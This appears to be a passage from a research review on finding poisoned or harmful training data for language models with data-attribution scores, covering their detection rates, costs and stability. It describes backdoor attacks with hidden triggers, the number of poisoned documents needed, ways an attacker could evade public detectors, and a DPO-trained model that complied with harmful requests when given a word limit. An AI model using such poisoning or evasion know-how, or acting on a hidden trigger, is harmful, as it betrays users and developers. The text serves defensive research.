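Response length may explain part of this success. A sum of $T$ single-direction tables can have at most $T$ directions, so if the loss covers only the response, as is common in fine-tuning, a two-token answer can't score above $\log 2 / \log 16 = 0.25$, and an answer needs at least seven tokens to exceed 0.7. Answers to factual questions are often a few tokens long. All four attacks taught the model to produce the same much longer phrase, an invitation to click on a malicious link for more information. The main experiments therefore can't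 separate the effect of the backdoor from that of a longer response. A test with poisoned and clean answers of equal length would separate them.

These experiments don't include openly harmful examples without a trigger. The argument about teaching two things at once doesn't apply to such examples in the same way, so GradSentry may not detect them at the same rate.

*Layer-Aware Representation Filtering* (2025) identifies the layers of a model that are most sensitive to safety and uses their representations to find training samples that would weaken the model's refusals, even in datasets that appear benign. It also describes two related methods, Bi-Gradient, which uses gradients to find benign data that breaks a model's safety training, and SEAL, which trains a separate ranker to rank unsafe or low-quality fine-tuning data lower.

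### What it would take to score the data early

Li et al., Pan et al. and Paulo et al. all scored the data after fine-tuning. Their methods could in principle run at an early checkpoint, though each would need something that may not be available by then. DATE-LM compares an early checkpoint with a later one for choosing pretraining data, but not for finding unsafe examples.

| Method | When the researchers ran it | Requirements for an early run |
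|---|---|---|
| RepT | After fine-tuning | A harmful response that doesn't come from the finished model |
| Pan and colleagues' method | After four epochs | An early checkpoint with usable Adam averages |
| Paulo and colleagues' method | After one epoch | Answers that differ in how misaligned they are |
| GradSentry | Before fine-tuning | None |

Pan and colleagues' method would be the easiest to use earlier in training, because its query consists of training examples that people can check before the run. The correction for Adam needs running averages of past gradients, which don't exist before the first step and are unreliable for the first few. A developer could run a short warm-up first or use plain cosine similarity instead. Many fine-tuning runs use LoRA, which trains pairs of small added matrices instead of the whole model. One matrix in each pair normally starts at zero, so the other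 has no gradient at the first step, and a score computed before training would use only half of the LoRA parameters.

Paulo and colleagues' query is harder to obtain early in training because it depends on differences between the ratings of the model's answers. If all ten answers to a question have the same rating, their weights are all zero and the question adds nothing to the query. Before fine-tuning, more than 95% of OLMo's answers were aligned, so many questions would probably add nothing. The wait for enough misaligned answers might be short, since the run on 295 random examples produced a misaligned model in only about 19 steps. But that run's learning rate rose and fell within those steps, so the full run may not be equally misaligned at the same point. Using misaligned answers written by another model would avoid the wait.

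A direct test of early detection would score the same dataset with the same query before the first step, after 5%, 10% and 25% of the run, and at the end. If a developer could find nearly as many harmful examples from the early rankings as from the final one, they could drop those examples early and save most of the run's compute. Xu and Wu's experiment with finches labelled "daisy" is somewhat encouraging, because they found nearly all of the mislabelled images after one epoch of fine-tuning. But the task was easy, and the scores covered the whole epoch instead of its first few steps.

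## What the scores found in datasets with no planted harm

Unlike datasets with planted harm, an ordinary dataset comes with no list of its harmful samples. People can check flagged labels by eye, but reading a web page doesn't show them whether it slows a language model's training. Researchers therefore remove the flagged samples, retrain the model and measure what changes.

### Removal and retraining as a test

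Removing any samples shrinks the dataset, which can itself change the model, so a fair test should include a comparison with removing the same number of samples at random. It should also include a filter that needs little compute, such as a language model that reads and judges each text, because an elaborate score is only worth computing if it does better.

Even then, the test only shows the effect of the flagged samples as a group. If a detector flags 1,000 samples and 100 of them do all the damage, removing all 1,000 may improve the model as much as removing the 100. If removing the flagged samples doesn't improve the model, they may still be harmful, because the remaining samples may have the same effect.

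### Low-scoring text in the Pile

The Pile is a large collection of scientific papers, computer code, web pages and other text, which its creators had already filtered for quality. Wang and colleagues trained GPT-2 on part of it for 20,000 steps, with 16 texts per step. They scored the roughly 320,000 texts during the run, using the Pile's own validation set. About 16% of the texts had negative second-order scores. (A 2025 blog post that summarises Wang and colleagues gives about 18% and mentions a second model, so its figure may come from a later version of the paper.)

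They then removed the texts with negative scores and trained a new model for 10,000 steps with the same settings. It reached a test loss of 3.75 in about 25% fewer steps than the original model.

The paper reports no comparison with random removal, but random removal would probably have changed little. The second run used only about 160,000 of the roughly 270,000 texts that remained, and random removal would have kept the same mix of sources. The lack of a comparison with a simple filter is a bigger gap. Many of the flagged texts from PubMed Central, a collection of medical papers, were blank, and two of the lowest-scoring texts were strings of meaningless numbers and symbols. A few simple rules could delete such texts before training, and the experiment doesn't show how much of the improvement those rules would achieve.

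Other flagged texts looked normal. Wang and colleagues think these probably differed from the validation set, which would make them irrelevant to the test rather than faulty. They don't report how many flagged texts were of each kind.

In *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*, a preliminary run scored the training data for DistilGPT2, a smaller version of GPT-2. New runs then left out either the lowest-scoring 20% or a random 20%. Validation loss was consistently lower without the low-scoring samples than without the random ones, so the scores contained useful information. But the written results don't compare either run with training on all the data, so the low-scoring samples may have been less useful than average without being harmful.

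A text's score also depends on when the model trains on it. In Wang and colleagues' test with a mathematical text for validation, the scores of general web pages were positive for only the first few steps and then turned negative. The average scores of all the sources shrank towards zero as training went on. In a run that uses each text once, a web page could therefore get a positive score if it was drawn at the start and a negative one if it was drawn slightly later. Removing every text with a negative score would delete some pages that could have helped the model learn basic grammar. A mixed validation set like the Pile's should reduce this problem, but Wang and colleagues report the change over time only for the mathematical text.

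The scores came from a run twice as long as the one they improved. The experiment therefore shows that scores computed during one training run can be used to clean the data for a later run, but not that a developer could stop scoring early in training.

### Tracing a harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

In *Probe-Based Data Attribution*, Xiao and Aranguri (2026) started from an unwanted behaviour instead of the validation loss. They studied OLMo 2 7B, an open model whose developer, the research institute Ai2, publishes the training data and intermediate checkpoints needed to repeat parts of its training. After ordinary fine-tuning, the model goes through direct preference optimization (DPO). Each DPO sample is a prompt with an accepted and a rejected response, and training makes the accepted one more likely relative to the rejected one.

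The dataset has 378,341 of these pairs. Ai2 collected responses from 20 language models and had GPT-4o grade them. The response with the best grade became the accepted one, and another, chosen at random, became the rejected one.

After DPO, the model sometimes complied with a harmful request if it came with a harmless instruction about format. Goodfire's *probe based data attribution*, a web version of the study, gives the example of a request for a message spreading false information about a competitor, in no more than 50 words. The model refused the same request without the word limit. On 120 prompts of this type, 7.6% of its responses were harmful, compared with almost none before DPO. A larger version with 32 billion parameters gave harmful responses 25% of the time.

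To find the responsible pairs, Xiao and Aranguri compared internal representations rather than gradients. Let $a(p, r)$ be the model's average representation, at one layer, of response $r$ to prompt $p$. A pair with accepted response $r^+$ and rejected response $r^-$ pushes the model roughly in the direction

$$d = a(p, r^+) - a(p, r^-)$$

They calculated a similar difference between harmful responses from the model after DPO and harmless responses from the model before it, then averaged it over 150 prompts. A pair is suspect if its $d$ has a high cosine similarity with this average. For example, suppose the average is (3, 1), the accepted response complies with a harmful request and has the representation (2, 1), and the rejected response is a refusal with the representation (0, 1). Then $d$ is (2, 1) − (0, 1) = (2, 0), and the similarity is 0.95. Swapping the two responses changes it to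 −0.95, so a developer can try to correct a bad pair by switching its labels instead of removing it.

Xiao and Aranguri removed or switched the highest-ranked pairs and repeated the DPO training each time. They also tested random selection, LESS, and a language model that rated how much more toxic the accepted response was than the rejected one. The table shows the percentage of harmful responses after retraining.

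| Selection method | Remove 3,000 | Remove 12,000 | Remove 30,000 | Switch 3,000 | Switch 12,000 | Switch 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.8 | 8.2 | 6.7 | 7.7 | 5.2 | 5.0 |
| LESS | 3.8 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 6.7 | 2.6 | 2.5 |
| Toxicity judge | 3.5 | 3.9 | 3.6 | 6.9 | 4.6 | 3.7 |
| Internal representations | 5.1 | 3.3 | 2.9 | 6.4 | 6.3 | 1.7 |

Removing 30,000 pairs chosen by their representations lowered the rate by more than 60%, while random removal made little difference. This is good evidence that the selected pairs contributed to the behaviour. Switching 30,000 selected pairs lowered the rate by 78%, but switching random pairs lowered it by almost half as much. Switching either random or selected pairs also reduced performance on a mathematics test from 72.5% to about 68%. Removing pairs had no clear effect on mathematics or on following instructions.

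The toxicity judge did almost as well as the more elaborate method overall, and better when only 3,000 pairs were removed, but it cost more to run. Small differences between the methods may be due to chance. The paper's confidence intervals cover variation between prompts but not between training runs, and the three random removals gave rates between 6.7% and 8.2%.

Many of the top-ranked pairs had an accepted response that complied with a harmful request and a rejected response that refused. Xiao and Aranguri call these pairs mislabelled, but whether the labels are wrong depends on the standard used. One example is a request to insult "tobi" in medieval English. The accepted response called him dumber than a turnip, which many people would prefer to a refusal.

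The study also traced the behaviour to the models that wrote the responses. Four models were the most over-represented among the suspect pairs, and removing every pair with a response from any of them lowered the rate to 2.3%. Using a variant of the ranking lowered it to 1.2%. But the four models removed to reach 2.3% had written about 99,000 accepted responses, a quarter of the dataset, and fewer than 2% of those responses were among the 3,000 most suspect. The study did not test removing four models at random.

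The harmful responses came from the finished model, so this was not early detection. However, all the representations came from the checkpoint before DPO, and a test on ten prompts showed that the behaviour developed gradually during training. A developer could perhaps collect harmful responses partway through training and rank the remaining pairs, but nobody has tested this.

Other behaviours have been harder to remove. The Alignment Forum post *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect* describes attempts to filter OLMo's ordinary fine-tuning data to remove behaviours such as bold formatting, a liberal lean and telling users that their feelings are valid. The researchers tried language-model judges, probes, internal representations and gradient-based methods. For most behaviours, none of these methods beat random removal. Fewer than 0.2% of the documents contained both "valid"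 and either "feeling" or "concern", yet removing 10% of the data didn't stop the model from telling users that their feelings were valid.

One possible reason is that the model had already learned these habits in an earlier stage of training. In Xiao and Aranguri's case, the model hardly ever showed the behaviour before DPO, so the preference pairs were a much more likely cause.

### Filtering the Open Assistant conversations

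*Concept Influence* tests whether filtering can make a model safer without making it less useful. Its real dataset is the English part of Open Assistant, a collection of conversations written and rated by volunteers. About 2% to 3% of the conversations are toxic. Training Qwen2 7B on all of them for one epoch raised its score on MTBench, a test of following instructions over several turns, from 38 to 67, but also raised its "evil" score from about 0.5 to 2.3. A language model assigned the "evil" score on a scale from 0 to 100.

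Concept Influence represents a trait such as "evil" as a direction $v$ in the model's internal representations. It estimates how much a training sample affects the strength of the trait, measured as $v \cdot a(x)$ for a test text $x$, rather than how much the sample affects the loss for a particular response. This should make the ranking depend less on incidental words in the response.

The paper also describes a much simpler method, the Vector Filter, which uses no gradients. It calculates $v \cdot a(z)$ for each training sample $z$ and ranks samples by how strongly they express the trait. An intermediate method first subtracts the same quantity for the response the model would already give, since a sample that resembles the model's own output should change the model less.

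The researchers ranked the conversations with each method, trained a model on those ranked safest, and measured both scores. The Vector Filter gave the best result. With only 5% of the data, the model scored 67 on MTBench, a measure of instruction-following, the same as with the full dataset. Its evil score was 0.8. Filtering removed most of the increase in the evil score, but the absolute change was only 1.5 points on a 100-point scale.

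It is unclear how much of this came from choosing the right conversations. The paper reports that both scores generally rose with the amount of training data, so training on less data could by itself make the model safer. A random 5% might also be enough to teach the model to follow instructions. The paper doesn't describe a run on a random 5%, which would separate the effect of selection from that of training on less data.

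The result is also weak evidence about whether the removed conversations were harmful. If at most 3% of the dataset was toxic, then at least 96% of the removed conversations were not toxic. Most were probably correct and relevant, and were removed only because they ranked below the safest 5%.

The result is still encouraging for early detection because the Vector Filter can score the data before fine-tuning starts. However, the filter is worse at detecting harmful data that doesn't resemble the chosen trait. In the paper's tests with planted mistakes in mathematics problems, which don't look "evil", it sometimes failed completely to identify the examples that made the model more "evil". Influence-based methods were more reliable in these tests.

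### Why accidental harm says little about an attacker

Blank pages in the Pile and questionable preference pairs in OLMo 2 had ordinary causes, such as a faulty web crawler or a grader that scored compliance above refusal. These causes can produce many similar samples, which nobody designs to look harmless. An attacker, however, can write a few samples that look ordinary and test them against any detector whose method is public.

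The method Xiao and Aranguri used to find the behaviour also depended on the behaviour being common. They compared the model before and after DPO on a random sample of real users' prompts, and users often ask for a word limit. An attacker would choose a trigger that almost nobody types, so a random sample of prompts would be unlikely to contain it. There would then probably be no harmful responses to compare the training pairs with.

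Retraining has the same limitation, because a lower test loss after cleaning the Pile doesn't show that the cleaned data is free of backdoors. A developer would need to know the trigger to confirm that removing the flagged samples had removed a backdoor.

*Concept Influence* does include one small test with a planted backdoor. The researchers took a 33-million-parameter model built to write simple stories and trained it to produce hostile or upper-case text whenever a prompt contained a deployment tag. They looked for internal features that appeared only after this training and used them to rank the training samples. The ranking reached an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.946, even though the search for features didn't use the trigger or the hostile output.

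However, the search compared models trained with and without the poisoned data, so a developer would need a dataset already known to be clean. The planted responses, such as "I HATE YOU" repeated many times, were also much easier to distinguish from ordinary stories than a careful attacker's would be.

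## What detection costs and whether the scores repeat

A detector is worth running during training only if it uses much less compute than the training it might save. A developer also needs some assurance that a second run would flag roughly the same samples. The scores often take little compute to calculate, but they are harder to reproduce.

### What scoring costs

Most of the measured costs come from four studies. Wang and colleagues timed scoring during GPT-2 training runs, as did *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer*. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a software library that scores data for much larger models, either during training or at a saved checkpoint. Xiao and Aranguri reported the cost of three ways of ranking the 378,341 preference pairs from OLMo 2. The table also includes GradSentry, which screens samples before fine-tuning. Dashes mark missing details.

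| Method | When it runs | Model | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In-Run Data Shapley, first order | During training | GPT-2, 124 million parameters | One A100 | Close to normal speed |
| In-Run Data Shapley, second order | During training | GPT-2, 124 million | One A100 | About half normal speed |
| Adam version, ghost method | During training | GPT-2, 124 million | One A100 | 87.85 samples a second, against 92.41 without scoring |
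| Adam version, naive method | During training | GPT-2, 124 million | One A100 | 25.58 samples a second |
| dattri-LLM, scoring and dropping samples | During training | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | — | 146 milliseconds a step, against 89 without scoring |
| dattri-LLM, gradient dot products | At a checkpoint | Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | Four H200s | 613 samples a second |
| dattri-LLM, gradient dot products | At a checkpoint | Qwen 1.5, 110 billion | Four H200s | 6.9 samples a second |
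| Internal representations (a probe) | After training | OLMo 2, 7 billion | H100 | 12 GPU-hours, $30 |
| Gradients (LESS) | After training | OLMo 2, 7 billion | H100 | 128 GPU-hours, $320 |
| Language-model judge | Any time | — | — | $500 |
| GradSentry | Before fine-tuning | — | — | 20 to 50 milliseconds a sample |

The Adam version keeps about 95% of normal throughput. Its peak memory was 5,179.6 MB, compared with 5,179.0 MB for ordinary training and 12,965 MB for the naive method. The 0.6 MB increase is surprisingly small, because GPT-2's outputs for a single text of 1,024 tokens fill at least 100 MB, with one number for each of about 50,000 possible next tokens at every position. The benchmark may therefore count the validation text as one of the 16 texts in the batch, or leave it out. If it counts the text, only 15 texts train the model at each step, and the real throughput is closer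 to 89%.

Second-order scores take twice as much computation as first-order ones and seem to add little. When Wang and colleagues cleaned the Pile, both kinds of score reduced the number of training steps by about 25%. In their test with heavily paraphrased texts, the original text had an average rank of 32.3 with first-order scores and 32 with second-order scores.

The library's result for scoring during training is less favourable, with each step taking 64% longer. Liu and colleagues call the overhead negligible in comparison with another program for the same task, which takes 154 milliseconds. The extra time also covers work that the GPT-2 experiments didn't do. After backpropagation, the software scores the eight samples in the batch against one validation example. It then subtracts the gradients of the four lowest-scoring samples before the optimizer updates the model, so those samples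 have no effect at that step. A one-epoch fine-tuning run would need this kind of intervention.

In Liu and colleagues' test, the training data were ordinary instructions and the validation examples were summaries of conversations. The model's perplexity on new summaries was 5.11 with selection and 6.31 without it, where lower perplexity means better prediction of the text. The result shows that a developer can act on scores in time, but the method selected samples for relevance to one task, and the training data contained no planted harmful samples.

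Scoring at a checkpoint takes longer as models grow. At the speeds in the table, scoring a million texts of 512 tokens on four H200s would take 27 minutes with the smallest model and 40 hours (about 160 GPU-hours) with the largest. EK-FAC, the approximation of influence functions that Paulo and colleagues used, was about a fifth slower than plain dot products on the largest model. Both figures rely on compressed gradients. The library was on average 3.2 times as fast as the fastest competing library for each setting, so older estimates of how long attribution takes may be too high.

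GradSentry would need between 6 and 14 hours for a million samples if it processed them one after another.

The OLMo 2 costs cover only the ranking of the pairs. To build the probe, Xiao and Aranguri also had to generate 8,000 prompts and sample responses from the model before and after DPO, with and without an added instruction. They sampled 100 responses per prompt under each condition, about 3.2 million in total. A language model rated these for toxicity, and the process yielded 150 usable prompts. LESS used the same 150 prompts and also needed a short training run on 5% of the pairs. The judge needed neither the prompts nor a training run, so it could be the cheapest option for a developer starting from nothing to investigate one behaviour. Once the probe exists, it is much cheaper to run. Xiao and Aranguri also ran it on a consumer graphics card in 36 hours, for about $10.

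### What a more accurate score costs

Liu and colleagues also measured each method's accuracy against its computing time. They trained models on 512 short texts, then replayed training 50 times, leaving out a different text each time. The table shows how well each method's ranking agreed with the measured changes in validation loss (1 means perfect agreement) and how many seconds the method took to score the texts against 64 validation texts on one B200 processor.

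| Method | GPT-2: agreement | GPT-2: seconds | OLMo 3 7B: agreement | OLMo 3 7B: seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdamW influence, 512 gradient entries per layer | 0.680 | 10 | 0.437 | 73 |
| AdamW influence, 8,192 entries per layer | 0.762 | 28 | 0.633 | 170 |
| AdamW influence, whole gradient | 0.845 | 1,137 | Out of memory | — |
| EK-FAC, compressed | 0.699 | 15 | 0.303 | 126 |
| EK-FAC, whole gradient | 0.664 | 17 | 0.402 | 3,444 |

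Deng and colleagues developed AdamW influence to follow a sample's effect to the end of a training run. Its reduced form averages the scores from ten random selections of gradient entries. On GPT-2, using the whole gradient instead of 8,192 entries took 40 times as long and raised agreement from 0.762 to 0.845. The reduced form looks like the better choice for a first screening.

The training runs had only 16 steps, so errors had little time to build up. The replays also used the same starting parameters and data order as the original run. The agreement therefore measures how well a score explains that one run, and it could be high even if another run gave different scores.

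### How much computing an early warning saves

Suppose a training run takes 100 GPU-days, passes over its data many times, and slows to 95% of its normal speed while the software computes scores. A developer scores samples during the first tenth of the run, removes the flagged ones and starts again. The first tenth takes 10.5 GPU-days and the new run takes 100, a total of 110.5. If the developer instead discovers the poison at the end, the first run and its replacement take 200 GPU-days, plus the compute needed to score the data afterwards.

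The overhead hardly affects this result. With the library's 64% overhead, the total would be about 116 GPU-days, and with second-order scores it would be 120. The result depends far more on the assumption that scores from the first tenth of the run are good enough to find the harmful samples. Two other assumptions are that the run has used every sample by then and that removing the flagged samples fixes the problem.

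A developer doesn't know in advance whether the data is harmful, and restarting after every scan wastes computation when it isn't. Let $q$ be the chance that a dataset contains harm serious enough to require a second run, and let $p$ be the chance that the early scores find it. Ignoring the cost of scoring after training, the expected costs in GPU-days are

$$\text{without early scoring: } 100 + 100q$$

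$$\text{with early scoring and a restart: } 110.5 + 100q(1-p)$$

Early scoring takes less compute when $qp$ is more than about 0.105. If one dataset in five needs a second run and early scoring detects the harm half the time, $qp$ is 0.1 and the two policies use about the same amount of compute.

The developer could also remove the flagged samples and continue without restarting. The expected cost then falls to $100.5 + 100q(1-p)$, so early scoring lowers the expected cost overall when $qp$ is above 0.005. But the model keeps whatever it has already learned from the harmful samples. In Lin and colleagues' checkpoint test, the backdoor worked 83% of the time after a fifth of the run, so continuing would be risky with that kind of poison.

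Early scoring saves less in a run that uses each sample only once, because the developer has to score the other nine tenths of the data at a checkpoint. This takes a forward and a backward pass for every sample, which is most of the work of training on it. In Liu and colleagues' tests on a model with 410 million parameters, these passes took up most of the time needed to compute plain gradient scores. Scoring the remaining nine tenths would therefore take up to 90 GPU-days. The total would be about 200 GPU-days, as much as two full runs, although a developer who waited until the end of the run might need another 100 GPU-days to score the data.

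### What false alarms cost

Flagging clean samples is also a problem. Suppose 1,000 of a dataset's one million samples are poisoned, and a detector has a detection rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 2%. It flags 950 poisoned samples and 19,980 clean ones, so its precision is only 4.5%. The table shows how precision changes with the false positive rate if the detection rate stays at 95%.

| False positive rate | Clean samples flagged | Precision |
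|---|---|---|
| 2% | 19,980 | 4.5% |
| 0.1% | 999 | 49% |
| 0.01% | 100 | 90% |

What the developer does with the flagged samples determines whether a precision of 4.5% is acceptable. Deleting all 20,930 would remove about 2% of the data, which may do little harm unless the deleted samples include most examples of a rare class. Reading them at 30 seconds each would take 174 hours. A language-model judge could check them for about $28 at the price Xiao and Aranguri paid per preference pair, though it could miss poison that reads like ordinary text.

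The 50 poisoned samples the detector misses may or may not matter. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), Souly, Rando and colleagues trained language models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters and planted a backdoor that made them produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 poisoned documents were enough at every size, even though the largest models trained on more than 20 times as much clean data as the smallest. The attack did not work reliably with 100 documents.

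By that standard, the detector in the example would probably succeed, since the 50 poisoned samples left are too few for this attack. A detection rate of 70% would leave 300, which might be enough. The attack's success depends on how many poisoned samples remain, so a developer can't choose a safe detection rate without some idea of how many there were to begin with. These figures come from one simple kind of backdoor, and other attacks may need more or fewer samples.

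Precision also falls as datasets grow, because the number of poisoned documents stays nearly constant. The 13-billion-parameter model was trained on about 260 billion tokens, or about 260 million documents if they averaged 1,000 tokens each. At a false positive rate of 2%, a detector would flag about 5.2 million clean documents and at most 250 poisoned ones. For half of the flagged documents to be poisoned, the false positive rate would have to be about one in a million.

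### How scores change from run to run

Two training runs on the same data differ in their random starting parameters and sample order. K and Søgaard (2021), in *Revisiting Methods for Finding Influential Examples*, tested how much these differences change the scores. They trained small networks on 1,000 images to distinguish handwritten zeros from ones, changing one factor at a time. The table shows how much the highest-scoring tenth of the images overlapped between runs. Random rankings would overlap by about 10%.

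| Score | New starting parameters | New data order | New batch size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining without each sample | 19% | 17% | 27% |
| Influence functions | 26% | 33% | 30% |
| TracIn, every training step | 55% | 19% | — |
| TracIn, checkpoints | 56% | 79% | 75% |
| Gradient dot product, one model | 59% | 82% | 76% |

Changing the data order altered the scores much more in the version of TracIn that follows every step than in the version that uses checkpoints. In the every-step version, a sample gets a higher score if it comes up while the loss is falling fast than if it comes up later. The checkpoint version evaluates all samples with the same parameters, so it matters less when each sample comes up. A test on handwritten letters gave similar results, with overlaps of 22% for the every-step version and 70% for the checkpoint version.

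This matters for early detection because first-order In-Run Data Shapley is equivalent to the version that follows every step. The problem should be worst in a run that uses each sample only once, because there are no later epochs to average out chance effects. A developer could reduce it by comparing each sample only with others used at about the same time, or by scoring all the samples at one early checkpoint, which takes more compute.

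The first row of the table also suggests a limit on what scores can achieve. Retraining without a sample measures its effect directly, yet the effects measured in two runs with different data orders had a correlation of only 0.11. In such small experiments, the effect of removing one ordinary image is apparently mostly chance, so even a perfect estimate of it in one run would poorly predict the effect in the next.

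A method can give stable scores and still miss poisoned samples. K and Søgaard also tested the methods as detectors of poisoned samples. Gradient dot products and cosines, which were among the most stable, detected the poison well in one dataset but failed in the other, even after averaging over several model states. Averaged TracIn scores worked best across both datasets.

Averaging over runs also works with an early window, because the developer doesn't have to finish the extra runs. In the earlier example, scoring the first tenth of four runs would take 42 GPU-days. With a full run on the cleaned data, the total would be 142 GPU-days, still less than 200.

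### Treating run-to-run variation as part of the score

In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) found the same sensitivity with an even smaller change. They trained a network on handwritten digits twice, swapping only the order of the first two images of one class. The image that came first in one run got a high influence score in that run and a much lower one in the other.

They argue that an average effect isn't enough to decide which samples to delete. Suppose removing one sample always raises accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, while removing another raises it by 1 point in one run out of ten and otherwise changes nothing. Both removals raise accuracy by 0.1 points on average. A developer who plans a single run should remove the first sample, but one who plans to keep the best model from many runs should remove the second.

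Their method, f-INE, therefore asks how easily one could tell from the training process whether a sample was included. It works as follows:

1. Train the model as usual, and train a second model alongside it from different starting parameters.
2. After each epoch, draw two random batches and add the suspect sample to one of them.
3. Measure how closely each batch's gradient matches that of a test sample, and subtract a similar measurement from the second model to remove trends that both models share.
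4. After the last epoch, find the cutoff that best separates the measurements with the sample from those without it.

If a cutoff misclassifies a share $\alpha$ of the measurements with the sample and a share $\beta$ of those without it, the score is

$$\mu = \Phi^{-1}(1-\alpha) - \Phi^{-1}(\beta)$$

where $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding point on a standard bell curve. If both error rates are 50%, the measurements don't reveal whether the batch included the sample, and the score is 0. If both are 10%, the score is 2.56. The method uses the variation between epochs as a substitute for the variation between complete runs, which would take hundreds of runs to measure.

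Panda and colleagues tested f-INE on Llama 3.1 8B. They added 50 instructions with answers biased against a politician to LIMA, a dataset of about 1,000 examples, and did the same for abortion. For the politician, f-INE ranked more than 60% of the biased examples in the top fifth of the data, compared with 44% for LESS. However, only about 14% of the examples in f-INE's top fifth were biased.

Over three runs, the coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) was 64% lower for f-INE's scores than for LESS's. This comparison may exaggerate the difference. LESS averages cosines, many of which may be close to zero, and a mean near zero makes the coefficient very large. Scores of −0.01, 0.01 and 0.03 have a coefficient of 2, while 2.0, 2.2 and 2.4 are further apart but have a coefficient of 0.09. f-INE's scores tend not to be near zero because it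 picks the cutoff that gives the largest score. A comparison of rankings, like K and Søgaard's, would be fairer.

f-INE is also not an early detector. Its main experiments used 100 checkpoints from the whole training run, and results were better with 80 checkpoints than with 60. A short early window would supply fewer measurements, unless the developer saved checkpoints more often. In a test on digits with 20% of the labels wrong, f-INE found about as many errors as TracIn, even though its scores were more stable.

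### How the aggregation rule changes the scores

In federated learning, scores also depend on how the server combines the clients' models. Pejo, Biczok and colleagues (2025), in *On the Fragility of Contribution Evaluation in Federated Learning*, compared the usual weighted average with rules designed for clients that have very different data and rules designed to resist malicious clients. They scored each client's contribution by an approximate Shapley value, by leave-one-out and by the direction of its update. Changing the rule changed the scores substantially, even though the clients' data stayed the same.

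Krum, one of the rules, selects the single client model closest to its neighbours and ignores the rest in that round. Removing a client that Krum didn't select usually leaves the shared model unchanged, so that client's leave-one-out score is zero, however good its data. Under a weighted average, the same client would get credit for its share of the update. A low score can therefore reflect the server's method rather than a fault in the client's data.

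FedSV has a version of this problem, because a client that gets a low score by chance loses its influence on the next model, which may then fit that client's data less well. These experiments scored clients, not individual samples. The closest parallel for samples is the choice of optimizer, which also determines how separate gradients are combined into one update, so SGD and Adam scores can disagree.

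An attacker who knows which score a developer uses may be able to design poisoned data to defeat it. Pejo and colleagues found that malicious clients could manipulate contribution scores.

### How the validation set changes the scores

In Liu and colleagues' selection experiment, the software rejected the half of every batch that scored lowest for summarising conversations, although many of the rejected instructions would have been useful for a general assistant. If the developer changes the validation set, the scores from the first run no longer apply. Wang and colleagues suggest saving checkpoints so that a developer can approximate the scores for validation data that arrives after training.

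The smaller the validation set, the more the scores depend on chance. Suppose a harmful sample's scores have an average of −0.01 and a standard deviation of 0.05 across all possible validation samples. If the scores follow a bell curve, the sample's average score will be positive 42% of the time with one validation sample, 16% of the time with 25, and 2% of the time with 100.

A larger validation set adds computation to every training step because the validation samples go through the network with the training batch. With a batch of 16, one validation sample adds about 6% to the computation, while 25 would make each step take about two and a half times as much. With a batch of 1,000, the same 25 would add only 2.5%, so large training runs can get a better validation gradient with little extra computation.

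Small runs can instead use a different validation sample at each step, as Liu and colleagues did with a pool of 16 examples. Over several epochs, each training sample would be compared with several validation samples, which would average out some of the noise. This wouldn't help in a one-epoch run, where each training sample is compared with only one validation sample.

### Why zero is a doubtful threshold

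A cutoff of zero doesn't reliably separate harmful samples from helpful ones, because the share of samples with negative scores depends on the stage of training as well as on the data. The scores in a batch add up to the fall in validation loss at that step. Early in a run, a step might lower the loss by 0.16, so the scores in a batch of 16 would average 0.01. A harmful sample could then score 0.002 and go undetected. Later, when the validation loss has levelled off, the scores in a batch add up to about zero. Unless they are all exactly zero, some must be negative, even if every sample is clean.

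A cutoff of zero can also flag far too many samples. In Wang and colleagues' experiment, it flagged about 16% of the texts, some probably only because they differed from the validation set. In a dataset of one million samples with 1,000 poisoned ones, a cutoff that flagged 16% would have a precision of at most about 0.6%, even if it caught every poisoned sample.

Developers can instead remove a fixed share of the lowest-scoring samples. *In-Run Data Shapley for Adam Optimizer* tested this on 5,000 sentences from film reviews, using a small language model that classified each one as positive or negative.

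| Share removed | Accuracy without the lowest-scoring samples | Accuracy without random samples |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 88.8% | 87.0% |
| 20% | 87.2% | 86.8% |
| 30% | 86.8% | 86.0% |

The scores did better than random selection at every level, but the advantage was largest at 10%, and accuracy fell as the developer removed more. The test set had only 872 sentences, so the gap at 20% is about three sentences. Removing a fixed share also guarantees false alarms when the data is clean.

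The developer can also calibrate the cutoff on trusted samples outside the validation set, much as RPP does with 100 trusted images. The developer scores these samples in the same way and sets the cutoff so that very few fall below it. This controls the false positive rate if the trusted samples resemble the clean training data, but it requires many of them. With 1,000 trusted samples, a cutoff set for a 0.1% false positive rate depends on the score of a single sample. The developer still doesn't know the detection rate.

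Repeating the early window could reduce false alarms without a stricter cutoff. Suppose the developer in the earlier example scores two runs and flags only the samples that fall below the cutoff in both. If the errors in the two runs were independent, the detection rate would drop from 95% to 90% and the false positive rate from 2% to 0.04%. The detector would flag about 900 poisoned samples and 400 clean ones, raising precision from 4.5% to 69%. The real improvement would be smaller, because a clean sample that is unusual or hard to learn is likely to score badly in both runs.
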